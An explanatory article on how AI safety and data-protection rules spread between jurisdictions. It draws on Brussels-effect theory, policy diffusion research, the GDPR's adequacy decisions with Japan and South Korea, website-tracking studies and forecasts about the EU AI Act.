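# Which AI safety rules spread between jurisdictions, and which do not

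## What does it mean for a safety rule to spread abroad?

AI safety rules are laws and official standards meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most are only a few years old. The European Union adopted its AI Act, one of the first broad AI statutes, in 2024. South Korea and Japan have since passed lighter laws, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering the companies that build the most powerful models. Governments writing such rules look at what others have written and sometimes copy it.

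Political scientists call it diffusion when a rule in one jurisdiction (a country, a state, or a bloc such as the EU) influences the rules or conduct of others. The survey *Transnational diffusion* reports that researchers agree diffusion is a consequence of interdependence. A rule has therefore diffused only if the second government acted differently because of what the first one did. If two governments ban the same solvent because both have read the same medical study, that is not diffusion.

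### What the rules apply to

Some AI rules govern particular uses, such as a law that requires extra checks on software that ranks job applicants or reads medical scans, whoever built the underlying technology. Other rules govern the developers of the strongest general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding assistants. These rules deal with what such a model could do in anyone's hands, such as helping an attacker break into a power grid. The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Its duties apply to two kinds of technical object, AI systems and general-purpose AI models (Almada, 2025, *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*).

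Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Which models qualify changes as newer ones surpass them, and lawmakers want a test they can apply early. Several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a rough proxy for its capability. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

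How a safety rule can spread depends partly on whom it binds. A rule on how AI is used may bind thousands of hospitals, banks and employers, most of them local, while a rule on frontier developers binds a handful of companies that offer much the same model in many countries.

### Four "Brussels effects"

In the best-known account of how rules spread, *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford argued that the EU exports its standards without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation, because companies want access to its market. People now use "Brussels effect" for almost any European influence on foreign law. Greenleaf's article on the likely influence of the EU's AI law, *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four things the term is used to describe.

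A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to companies outside the territory that made it. The AI Act covers a company based anywhere in the world if people in the EU use the output of its AI system. Courts can read such provisions broadly. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes *Weltimmo*, a data protection case about a company that was registered in Slovakia but ran a property website aimed at Hungary and kept a representative there. The EU's highest court treated the company as established in Hungary. Although both countries belong to the EU, the court's method matters more widely because it looked at what the company did and gave little weight to where it was registered.

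Legislative emulation, which lawyers call de jure adoption, happens when another jurisdiction writes the rule, or a version of it, into its own law. In de facto adoption, companies follow the rule in places where no law requires them to. Bradford mainly had this effect in mind. The EU can also get its standards into international agreements or technical standards, which other countries then put into their own law. Greenleaf counts that as indirect de jure influence.

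None of the four has to start in the EU. Bradford built on older research on the "California Effect", in which California's large market and strict consumer and environmental rules set the standard for other American states.

### When the market carries a rule

De facto adoption depends on conditions that many rules fail to meet. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
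|---|---|---|
| Market size | Foreign companies cannot afford to give up the market | EU rules on toxic metals and recyclable parts in cars changed Korean and Japanese manufacturers, but hardly touched American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish | The EU imposed record fines on Microsoft and Intel |
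| Strict standards | The rule is tougher than its rivals | Until the 1980s European firms adjusted to American consumer and environmental rules, which were then the stricter ones |
| Targets that cannot move away | Nobody can escape the rule by relocating | Europe's consumers stay where they are, whereas share trading could leave if the EU taxed it |
| Products that companies cannot split by market | One version for the whole world costs less than several | Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the goods |

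The first four conditions give a regulator power over companies that sell in its market, but a rule goes global only if the fifth holds too. Sometimes it holds for legal reasons. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal ended everywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the reason is technical, as when Google found it hard to isolate the data it collected in Europe. The condition fails when companies can easily treat markets differently. For example, film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and a multinational employer can give its European staff longer holidays than its staff elsewhere. Bradford adds that a strict rule gives companies a reason to invent ways of dividing what they could not divide before.

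Whether an AI rule spreads through the market depends a lot on how early in development it takes effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses the term "early forking" for a change to a basic feature at the start of development, after which a company that wants two versions has to maintain two sets of technology. A rule about how a developer trains a model would force the company to choose between doing that and selling one version everywhere. A rule requiring an on-screen notice would not, because a company can show the notice in some countries and not in others. Developer rules therefore seem more likely than many use rules to spread through the market, but only where they require changes to the model itself.

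Bradford also argues that exporting companies adapt first. Having paid for the change, they lobby their own governments to impose the same rule on competitors who sell only at home, and de jure adoption follows. On this account there is little reason to worry about whether the new law will work, since the leading companies already comply. Greenleaf disputes this sequence for data protection, where he thinks legislatures emulated EU law without companies leading the way. The order matters because a legislature that copies a rule before any company has changed its behaviour still has all the work of enforcement to do.

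### Why governments copy

Market pressure is only one reason governments adopt foreign rules. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to distinguish four mechanisms by which policies spread, tracking the adoption of three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

Governments may adopt a policy through learning, because officials judge that it has succeeded elsewhere, or through imitation, because they want to resemble another government that has it, whatever the policy does. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child avoiding a hot burner after seeing somebody touch it, and imitation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. Economic competition can discourage or encourage adoption. A city may hold back from a smoking ban for fear that diners will go to the next town, or may adopt its neighbours'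 policy where uniformity has economic benefits, as it does with infrastructure. Coercion means that a more powerful government forces or narrows the choice through trade sanctions, conditions on funding or, inside a federation, a law that overrides local ones. Such overriding laws can stop a rule from spreading, and the tobacco industry pressed American states to pass them for that purpose.

Shipan and Volden used a separate measure for each mechanism. They measured learning by how widely other cities in the same state had already adopted the rule, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had adopted it. They found evidence of all four mechanisms, though the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Large cities learned more from other cities than small ones did, were less affected by competition and imitated less.

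Shipan and Volden studied cities in one country dealing with one well-understood hazard, so their results apply only loosely to national AI laws. They concede that the categories blur in practice, since a restaurant smoking ban in a neighboring city can be both a lesson and a competitive threat. They could also treat widespread adoption as a chance to learn because health research had shown that smoking rules work. They warn that it is harder to say what anyone has learned where evidence of success is thin. Most AI safety rules are too new to have such a record, and a government that cites a foreign AI law as a proven model may be closer to imitating it than learning from it.

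Governments can still learn from one another without a proven model. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels Effect with "experimentalist governance", a theory in which no single jurisdiction sets the rules. In this theory, regulators facing the same uncertain problem watch each other's attempts and copy selectively, depending on how similar they think their circumstances are. Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum. Siegmann and Anderljung's reasons for copying EU rules on AI fall at various places along it. A government may think the rules are good, may want to spare companies that already comply with them a second set of duties, or may be responding to trade terms that the EU has attached.

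### Whether copied law works in new soil

Legal scholars were debating borrowed rules long before anyone regulated AI. In *Legal Transplants*, Watson (1974) argued that most of a society's law comes from elsewhere rather than growing out of that society. In a later essay with the same title, he argued that lawmakers borrow because it saves them the time and trouble of thinking, though borrowing may not serve the public or even the ruling elite.

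Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer, accepted that legal borrowing was common and asked when it was safe. *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974) places legal rules on a scale from a kidney to a carburettor. A carburettor from another car only has to be fitted properly, whereas a body may reject a transplanted kidney. The eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu would have put most rules near the kidney end, because he thought that climate, religion and custom tied law to its home. Kahn-Freund thought that these obstacles had shrunk as industrial societies grew alike, and that political obstacles had replaced them. On this view, a lawmaker should ask whether a foreign rule depends on a distribution of power that does not exist at home.

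One of Kahn-Freund's examples was British commercial law. Britain adopted international rules on bills of lading, the documents that cover goods at sea, but refused the Geneva conventions on cheques and bills of exchange. It refused them because its legal profession was proud of its own code of 1882 and had the influence to protect it, not because of anything in British trade. Kahn-Freund also noticed that the same words can mean different things in different countries. Britain's Race Relations Act of 1968 took over the wording of the American Civil Rights Act, yet "national origin" could mean something quite different in a country without America's long history of immigration.

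Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*, took that last point to its extreme. He argued that if a rule's meaning comes from the legal culture around it, the same sentence in two countries is two different rules, and only the words have moved. Watson replied by comparing a transplanted rule to a tomato plant that a gardener raises from seed and sells to a neighbour. The plant may flourish or wither in the neighbour's different soil and fertiliser. Watson agreed that a transplanted rule is no longer quite the same, but saw no reason to deny that a transplant had taken place.

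These scholars disagree partly because they looked at different things. Watson counted rules and concepts, which anyone can compare on paper. Kahn-Freund and Legrand cared about what courts, officials and interest groups then do with them. The legal theorist Twining lists assumptions that often slip into such discussions but can be wrong, including that governments do the exporting and importing, that a country receives a law at one particular moment, and that the law stays the same afterwards.

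### Four levels of spread

A rule can spread as wording, a legal duty, working institutions or changed conduct, so saying only that it has spread tells the reader very little.

Suppose a country called Arden requires every developer of a frontier model to tell the national AI office when its model causes or nearly causes serious harm, within ten days of the event. The office employs forty engineers, who can demand records and fine companies that fail to report. A neighbouring country, Belmark, likes the idea.

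Belmark's ministry first copies Arden's definition of a serious incident, word for word, into a national strategy that says developers "should" report such incidents. The wording has spread, but the strategy does not require companies in Belmark to do anything.

Two years later, Belmark's parliament changes "should" to "must" and adds a deadline and a fine. This creates a legal duty, but how much it matters depends on whom it binds. The duty applies to no one yet if Belmark has set its compute threshold higher than any developer has reached.

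Somebody also has to receive the reports. Belmark gives the job to two officials in its telecommunications ministry, who have no power to ask follow-up questions. Judging this level requires budgets, staff lists and a record of cases. Kahn-Freund's question about power also applies here. If Arden has its forty engineers because consumer groups fought for them, Belmark may never hire its own, because its consumer groups are weak.

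Conduct changes when developers report incidents they would otherwise have kept to themselves, or repair a model because they had to report on it. This is the hardest level to establish. Even if Belmark receives fifty reports in its first year, its statute has changed very little about how developers handle incidents if they were already writing the same reports for Arden and just sent Belmark copies.

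A rule need not pass through the levels in order. Corvia, a third country, has no reporting law, yet developers send its government the same reports because the documents already exist and sharing them earns goodwill for little effort. Corvia has the conduct without the wording, which is de facto adoption. One developer based in Corvia sells its model in Arden, so Arden's law binds it through extraterritorial reach, even though Corvia's parliament has never debated the matter. A count of countries with incident-reporting laws would include Belmark but not Corvia.

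## How did the GDPR spread?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on how companies and public bodies handle information about people. It has applied since May 2018, and politicians who want Europe's AI rules to spread often cite it. In 2019, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, both Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen called for a GDPR for AI. The GDPR has spread somewhat less than this comparison implies. Most countries now have laws that reflect its ideas, but far fewer have active regulators, and many companies give its protections only to Europeans.

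### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

Governments began to worry about computers and personal records in the late 1960s, and Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. As more countries followed, officials feared that some would block data from leaving the country in the name of privacy. Two international agreements set common principles to prevent this. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, issued non-binding guidelines in 1980. A year later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened a binding treaty, Convention 108, for signature.

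The EU's Data Protection Directive followed in 1995. A directive sets aims and leaves each member state to write its own law, so the details differed from country to country. Article 25 of the directive let personal data leave the EU only for countries with an "adequate level of protection", which put pressure on governments outside the EU. Canada responded early, passing a federal privacy law in 2000. *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) cites an account that getting the EU's approval was a key concern in drafting the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave that approval in December 2001.

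The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and applies directly in every member state. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) lists seven rights that people have under the GDPR: to see their data, correct it, erase it, move it to another service, stop its processing, object to its use and resist profiling. Much of this was already in the directive. The larger change was that national regulators could now fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Foreign legislatures therefore had a European text to copy for two decades before the GDPR, but the fines gave companies a strong new reason to obey only in 2018.

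### What other countries copied

Greenleaf has surveyed the world's data privacy laws every two years since 2011. By March 2025, 172 countries had such a law (Greenleaf, *172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have joined the list since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Greenleaf's companion survey, *Global data privacy laws 2025*, added 12 countries for 2023 and 2024, and was the first in the series to conclude that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. The IAPP, a professional association, counts jurisdictions rather than countries, and its *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* finds data protection frameworks in 179 of 240.

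A 2012 study by Greenleaf, which Siegmann and Anderljung summarise, tested how closely national laws outside Europe followed the 1995 directive. It looked for ten elements that were in the directive but in neither the OECD guidelines nor Convention 108, so countries could not have taken them from those two older agreements. The study covered 33 of the 39 national laws then in force outside Europe. Nineteen of the 33 had at least seven of the ten elements, and 13 had at least nine.

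Limits on sending data abroad were among the most common provisions, appearing in 28 of the 33 laws, though their strength varied widely and those in Malaysia and Hong Kong had not yet come into force. These limits help the other provisions spread, because a country that copies them can press its own trading partners to adopt similar rules. Japan has since drawn up a list of countries to which Japanese data may be sent.

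The rules that the GDPR itself introduced spread less evenly at first. In 2018 Greenleaf gave early examples from Asia. He named six countries that required companies to report data breaches, but one each for data portability (Malaysia), fines of up to 4% of turnover (South Korea) and a right to be forgotten (Indonesia). California may also have influenced the breach-reporting rules, since it had required breach notices from 2003.

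Rules that limit the adopting government itself seem the least likely to spread, since a legislature can copy consumer rights without giving up any of its own power. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people GDPR-like protection against private companies, but Siegmann and Anderljung find that it does not restrain the state's own use of data.

### How an adequacy decision works

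An adequacy decision is the Commission's finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without one, a European company that wants to send customer records to a payroll firm in Manila usually has to sign standard contract terms with that firm and check whether local law would let the firm honour them. With one, it can send the records much as it would within the EU. This saves work on every contract, so exporters in the other country have a reason to press their own government to seek a decision.

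The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The Commission examines the country's law and practice. It looks at individuals' rights, access to courts, the independence of the regulator, the treaties the country has joined, and the powers of police and intelligence services to obtain data.
2. It compares all this with EU law. The EU's highest court has held that protection must be "essentially equivalent", which does not mean identical.
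3. The two sides negotiate over the gaps. The country may amend its law, adopt extra rules for European data or give written assurances.
4. The Commission publishes a draft. A board of the EU's national data protection regulators gives an opinion, which does not bind the Commission, and representatives of the member states vote.
5. The Commission adopts the decision and reviews it at least every four years. It can suspend or repeal the decision, and the court can strike it down.

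The court has twice used that power to end arrangements with the United States: the Safe Harbor agreement in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in 2020. Siegmann and Anderljung treat these agreements as a sign of American bargaining power, because the Commission had approved both even though American law did not meet the EU's standard. Even so, about 4,500 American companies had publicly affirmed the Safe Harbor principles by 2015. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023.

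#### Japan, 2019

Japan had already rebuilt its privacy regime before the final talks. Previously, each ministry oversaw its own industries, but a 2015 reform created a single independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission.

Several gaps remained, and Japan closed them with Supplementary Rules that bind Japanese businesses only when they handle data from the EU. Under these rules, information about a European's sex life, sexual orientation or trade union membership counts as sensitive. Europeans can also use their rights over data due for deletion within six months, which Japanese law exempted at the time. The rules tighten the conditions for passing European data on to other countries. Japan's government also gave written assurances about access by police and security agencies, and set up a channel for complaints from Europeans.

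The Commission adopted its decision in January 2019, and on the same day Japan recognised the EU's protection as equivalent to its own. Under this arrangement, Japanese companies had to give personal data from the EU more protection than data from Japan. Japan's parliament removed part of the difference with a 2020 amendment, effective in 2022, that abolished the six-month exemption for everyone.

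In *Global Data Privacy*, Schwartz (2019) questions the conventional view that the EU polices privacy worldwide by acting alone and relying on its market power. The Japanese case gives good reason to question it, because Japan and the EU bargained, each recognised the other's data protections, and Japan limited most of its concessions to European data.

#### South Korea, 2021

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act of 2011 was already strict on paper and required companies to obtain consent. But the country's talks with the EU stalled because its data protection commission was largely advisory, while ministries and the communications regulator held the main powers to investigate and punish.

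In early 2020 the Korean parliament amended the act and gave those powers to the data protection commission, which became an independent central agency that August. Korea also accepted extra safeguards for European data. For example, a company that receives such data from someone other than the person concerned has to inform that person, and the conditions for sending the data onward are tighter. The European Commission adopted its decision in December 2021. The decision doesn't cover personal credit information supervised by Korea's financial regulator, over which the data protection commission has no authority.

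Adequacy was most effective in Japan and Korea, where copying the GDPR's text was not enough because the EU also examined who enforced the law. But by Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 count, the Commission had approved only 14 jurisdictions, at a time when about 145 countries had data privacy laws. The hope of approval may have influenced more governments than received it, but adequacy alone cannot explain most of the copying.

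### Article 3 and Convention 108

The GDPR also applies directly to companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there, even free ones, or monitor their behaviour (Article 3). Many websites do this. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) found that 53% of the 500 most popular websites in the United States were also among the top 500 in at least one EU country.

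Article 3 gave such companies a reason to build a compliant system for handling data, whatever their own parliament decided, but it did not require them to use that system for people outside the EU. It is also harder to enforce against a company with little to lose in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, gathers photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching the faces in them. Hamburg's data protection authority found its conduct illegal but issued only a narrow order that did not apply across the EU.

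The GDPR spread further through contracts than through Article 3, which defines its territorial scope. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply, and multinational clients put similar pressure on Australian software firms with no European customers. A rule that spreads this way can affect a small company that has never dealt with a European regulator.

Convention 108 influenced governments. Countries outside Europe can join it, and Uruguay became the first to do so in 2013. Its principles are broad, such as collecting data fairly and keeping it accurate, and Greenleaf found its ten core elements in all 126 national data privacy laws he counted in 2018. Under the GDPR's preamble, the Commission should also consider whether a country has joined the convention when it assesses adequacy, so joining can help a country obtain an adequacy decision.

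Part of the credit may belong to the convention, which came 14 years before the directive and helped to inspire it. Some scholars therefore prefer to speak of a "Strasbourg Effect". When a law contains only the convention's principles, it is hard to tell whether its drafters were following the convention or the directive. Greenleaf's 2012 study suggests that the EU had considerable influence of its own, since so many countries had adopted elements found only in the directive.

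### Did companies change what they did elsewhere?

In 2018 Google and Facebook announced changes to comply with the GDPR and applied their revised policies worldwide, as Bradford's market theory predicts. Researchers have since checked whether other companies did the same, with mixed results.

The most favourable evidence comes from Canada. In the run-up to the GDPR, Mahieu and colleagues recruited people in Canada and the EU to ask 35 multinational airlines and social media companies for copies of their personal data, and compared the answers with those from similar studies in 2013. Canada made a good test because its federal law had not changed in between. Companies had become better at answering both Canadians and Europeans. Mahieu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the EU's new willingness to enforce, since the right of access itself was old. That is plausible, but public attention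 to privacy also grew a lot in the five years between the two sets of requests.

*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) found much weaker evidence that the GDPR spread. It tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Between April and July 2018, the average American policy grew by 16.7%, while the average policy on European sites grew by 59.6%. Frankenreiter also compared the American and European policies of 67 services that had separate versions. In 33 of them, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European version.

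A longer policy does not necessarily contain more rights, so the study's coders also read the policies of 150 American and 96 European sites. They looked for nine things the GDPR requires, seven of them consumer rights, and recorded whether Americans could use each one or only Europeans could. By October 2018 the American sites offered Europeans an average of 2.98 of the nine and Americans 1.23. Only 10 of the American sites (6.7%) offered Americans more than half of the nine, while 52 offered Europeans more than half.

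Airbnb's policy shows how easily a company can limit a privacy right to users in some jurisdictions. In April 2018, Airbnb told users worldwide that they could ask it to erase their data. By January 2019, it had added the words "in certain jurisdictions", which withdrew the right from users in most of the world.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that 75% of firms in their hand-coded sample used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. This appears to contradict Frankenreiter's finding, but the two are partly compatible because a firm can make different promises to different readers in one policy, as Airbnb did. Frankenreiter's measure is the better guide to what Americans gained because it records who may use each right.

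The two studies also disagree about motive. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think the cost of keeping different standards within one firm explains the spillover, in line with Bradford's theory. Frankenreiter doubts that cost was the main reason even for the companies that did extend their protections, which may have wanted to please customers or look virtuous. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also found that spillovers were more common where a company had a physical presence in the EU, which suggests that compliance staff carry norms and resources across borders. Fear of European penalties for the American policy did not explain the pattern.

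#### What websites do

Some researchers have measured what websites do rather than what their privacy policies promise. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that they reduced their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR took effect. Sites aimed at audiences outside the EU did so too, though the law did not apply to them. Google, already the largest provider, gained market share, so much of the loss seems to have fallen on smaller providers.

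The GDPR's effect outside Europe may not have lasted. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) cites evidence that some benefits to users outside the EU shrank after the first months. It also compared archived pages of 85 control-group websites and found that 94% did not change their privacy notices or settings when the GDPR took effect. Archived pages don't show what a company does with data on its own servers, so the comparison may have missed changes there.

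The most recent large measurement is in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* by Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026). In January 2025 they visited the same popular websites from servers in ten countries and recorded each connection to an advertising, analytics or social media tracker. They didn't click on anything, which in the EU should count as refusing consent. For the 420 sites that loaded everywhere, visits from Germany and Spain produced an average of 4.8 tracker connections per site, compared with 9.7 for visits from the other eight countries.

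Cookie banners, the notices that tell visitors about tracking or ask for their consent, followed a similar pattern:

| Where the site showed a banner | Number of sites (of 420) |
|---|---|
| All ten countries | 119 |
| Exactly two countries | 72, of which 68 chose Germany and Spain |
| Exactly three countries | 40 |
| No country | 97 |

The 119 sites, or 28%, would be expected if some companies found a single worldwide version simpler. The 68 sites that showed banners only in Germany and Spain evidently detected their visitors' locations. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", protecting people in the EU but doing little for others. Their study shows only correlation, and a banner is a poor measure of privacy. Still, the difference in tracking on identical sites is hard to explain unless the law played some part.

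### How much of this did the GDPR cause?

Greenleaf had already counted 126 countries with data privacy laws in 2018, so nearly three quarters of the 172 countries cannot have passed their first law because of the GDPR. Many were following the directive or Convention 108, so they still show European influence, but of a slower kind that began decades earlier. The GDPR's own effect is easier to see in revisions. In 2019 and 2020, 13 countries passed new data privacy laws and another 13 updated old ones, and the GDPR influenced almost all of them.

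Governments also had different reasons for following Europe. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, maps GDPR-style laws and attributes them partly to concerns that other countries share with Europe and partly to the wish to keep data flowing. Countries with those concerns would have passed some sort of law without the EU, though perhaps a different one. Albania's law of December 2024 explicitly aligns with the GDPR, but Albania is a candidate for EU membership and has to adopt EU law to join, so it shouldn't be counted with Japan, which followed Europe as part of a trade bargain.

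California is a disputed case. Siegmann and Anderljung cite its Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 as an example of de jure adoption because it resembles the GDPR in many ways. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021), in *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, contrast the two laws and treat California as a regulator with its own influence. The GDPR, together with the EU's separate rules on cookies, requires a website to ask before it tracks a visitor for advertising, while California lets the site track until the visitor objects. Other American states then had two models to choose from, so counting all their laws as derived from the GDPR overstates its reach.

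The evidence is weakest for Bradford's expectation that companies that have already adapted to EU rules will lobby for similar rules elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of such lobbying in the EU's favour, and it concerned environmental management, not privacy. The heads of Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company called for an American privacy law after 2018, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive one. This supports Greenleaf's view that legislatures did not wait for companies to lead.

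Some critics argue that governments copied the GDPR too readily. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that European-style digital rules impose compliance costs and limits on data use that are too heavy a burden for poorer countries. ITIF is a think tank that campaigns against such rules. Its argument applies mainly where governments enforce these laws, and many have so far done so only weakly.

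### Laws without regulators, and a model in revision

Yu and colleagues graded the ten jurisdictions by how actively they enforce privacy rights. Only Germany and Spain rated high. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. Australia, Canada, South Korea and California rated medium because their regulators mostly pursue a few prominent cases. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa rated low.

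Brazil modelled its law closely on the GDPR, but its regulator has so far punished mainly failures such as data breaches, and many of the first offenders were public bodies. Singapore and South Africa have had their laws for more than a decade but have done little to enforce consent. India passed its act in 2023 and has only recently issued the rules that bring it into force. Some countries get a regulator only years after passing the law, if at all. IAPP reports new enforcement agencies in Ecuador and Indonesia, for example, which passed their statutes in 2021 and 2022.

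South Korea is more puzzling, because it reformed its regulator to satisfy the EU. In the crawl by Yu and colleagues, 75.9% of popular Korean sites connected to at least one tracker, yet only 1.8% showed a cookie banner, although Korean law requires prior consent. These sites used fewer trackers each than most, about as many as Spanish ones, and the absence of a banner does not prove a breach. But the figures suggest that a country can have an independent regulator with real powers while its websites routinely behave quite differently from what the law describes.

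Meanwhile, the EU is revising the GDPR itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed cuts to it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would no longer count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. Companies would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it posed a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so, up from 72. The proposal would also make it easier for AI developers to justify training models on personal data.

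One part of the package takes up an idea that American states tried first, reversing the usual direction of influence. The Commission wants browsers to be able to send websites an automatic signal of a user's privacy choices. California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon already recognise such a signal as a valid way to opt out.

If the EU loosens its definitions, countries that copied the older ones into their statutes could end up stricter than the EU on some points, and would have to decide whether to loosen their own laws too. They could stay stricter, since adequacy sets only a minimum, but a lower minimum would give other governments less reason to raise their standards.

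### Features to look for in an AI law

The history of data protection suggests six things to check before predicting that an AI law will spread. The table lists the six, starting with those that changed foreign law and ending with those that mainly affected companies.

| Feature | What it did for data protection | What to check in an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for foreign governments | The prospect of free data flows shaped laws in Canada, Japan and South Korea | Whether other countries gain something valuable by matching the law, and lose it if they fall short |
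| A test that covers institutions | South Korea gave its regulator independence and powers | Whether anyone examines the foreign regulator as well as the foreign statute |
| An older common text | Convention 108 and the OECD guidelines gave legislatures shared principles to start from | Whether a treaty or set of principles exists that countries outside the bloc can join or copy |
| Reach that follows the user | Article 3 made foreign companies build compliant systems for people in the EU | Whether the duty depends on where users are or on where the company is |
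| Credible penalties | Canadians got better answers as the EU prepared to enforce a right that was already old | Whether the regulator has staff, powers and a record of fines |
| High cost of separate versions | Weak in practice: many companies limited rights or banners to Europeans | Whether a company can confine compliance to one market by editing a clause or checking a visitor's location |

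## Has the EU AI Act spread in the same way?

The EU AI Act has spread only in part. Since it entered into force in August 2024, several countries have adopted its practice of sorting AI systems by risk, but few have adopted its checks and penalties. While the GDPR gives people rights over their data, the AI Act regulates what companies may put on the European market, much like the EU's rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. This difference affects how the Act can spread.

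### How the Act works

Under European product-safety law, a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. The manufacturer puts the "CE" mark on a toy or a kettle to declare that it meets them. The AI Act extends this method to software and bases the requirements on what the software is for.

The Act bans a few uses of AI. For example, a company may not sell a system that manipulates people into seriously harmful choices, and police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and AI used for sensitive decisions such as hiring, marking exams or granting asylum.

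Suppose a firm in São Paulo wants to sell a bank in Madrid software that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm will have to:

1. Set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and check that its training data suit the purpose.
2. Write technical documentation, make the software keep logs, and give the bank's staff a way to oversee and override it.
3. Carry out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements. The firm can do this itself for hiring software, whereas many medical devices need an outside body.
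4. Appoint a representative in the EU, enter the software in an EU database and apply the CE mark.
5. Watch how the software performs after the sale and report serious incidents.

Other systems are subject to lighter rules or none. Users must be told that a chatbot is a machine, and AI-generated images, sound and video must be marked as such. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Fines for the worst breaches reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

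### Why there is no adequacy decision for AI

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, so the Commission can reward a country with good privacy law by letting data flow there. The AI Act offers no similar reward because it controls which AI systems enter the EU market. If Brazil passed an identical Act, the firm in São Paulo would still have to complete all five steps before selling to Madrid, so Brazilian exporters would have no new reason to press their government for a law.

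The AI Act's closest equivalent to an adequacy decision is an agreement that allows a testing body outside the EU to carry out conformity assessments. This can save a foreign manufacturer time and money. But the testing body applies the EU's requirements, so its country gains nothing by adopting them for products sold at home.

Siegmann and Anderljung considered whether trade conditions might lead other countries to copy the Act. They called this "currently implausible" because the Commission's first draft lacked provisions such as equivalence clauses, which would let compliance with another set of rules count as compliance with the Act.

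### What forecasters expected

Siegmann and Anderljung still expected parts of the Act to spread. By the estimates they used, the EU accounted for between 5% and 20% of the world's spending on AI, so large companies were unlikely to leave that market. For each provision of the draft, they asked whether a company would find it cheaper to comply everywhere or only in Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the high-risk rules were the most likely to spread. A company that has built record-keeping and risk management into a medical device or a staff-scheduling tool saves little by removing them for other markets. They expected less spread for credit scoring and government systems, which often differ by country anyway. They thought bans would rarely spread through the market, since a company has no compliant version of a banned product to sell elsewhere. Labels, like other on-screen notices,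 might not spread either.

Brookings, an American think tank, disagreed about labels. In its 2022 analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, it expected chatbot disclosure to spread widely, but the rules on AI in hiring and other services to have a patchier effect. It also expected some companies to separate their European operations from their other operations.

Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure that foreign legislatures would follow the EU. They thought the high-risk requirements might come to define responsible AI development worldwide, especially in countries that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. But they warned that similar laws do not prove European influence. Copying a European law may also achieve little. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, which had led to little litigation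 in the EU itself.

The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu worried about the Act spreading because, in Crum's account, it aims to protect fundamental rights but relies on the narrower tools of product safety, so countries that copy it will copy that weakness. Product-safety law assesses harms by their likelihood and severity. This works well for a saw that might cut off a finger, but less well for a benefits system that treats thousands of claimants slightly unfairly, where no single case looks serious.

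Writing alone in 2025, Almada predicted that the Act would have some influence abroad but less than the GDPR. The EU has limited power to legislate on fundamental rights, so other countries may go further, and a company that complies with the Act might still break stricter rules elsewhere. That would make the Act less likely to meet one of Bradford's five conditions, that the exported rule be the strictest. Many governments also lack the experts to run checks on high-risk AI, even if they want to.

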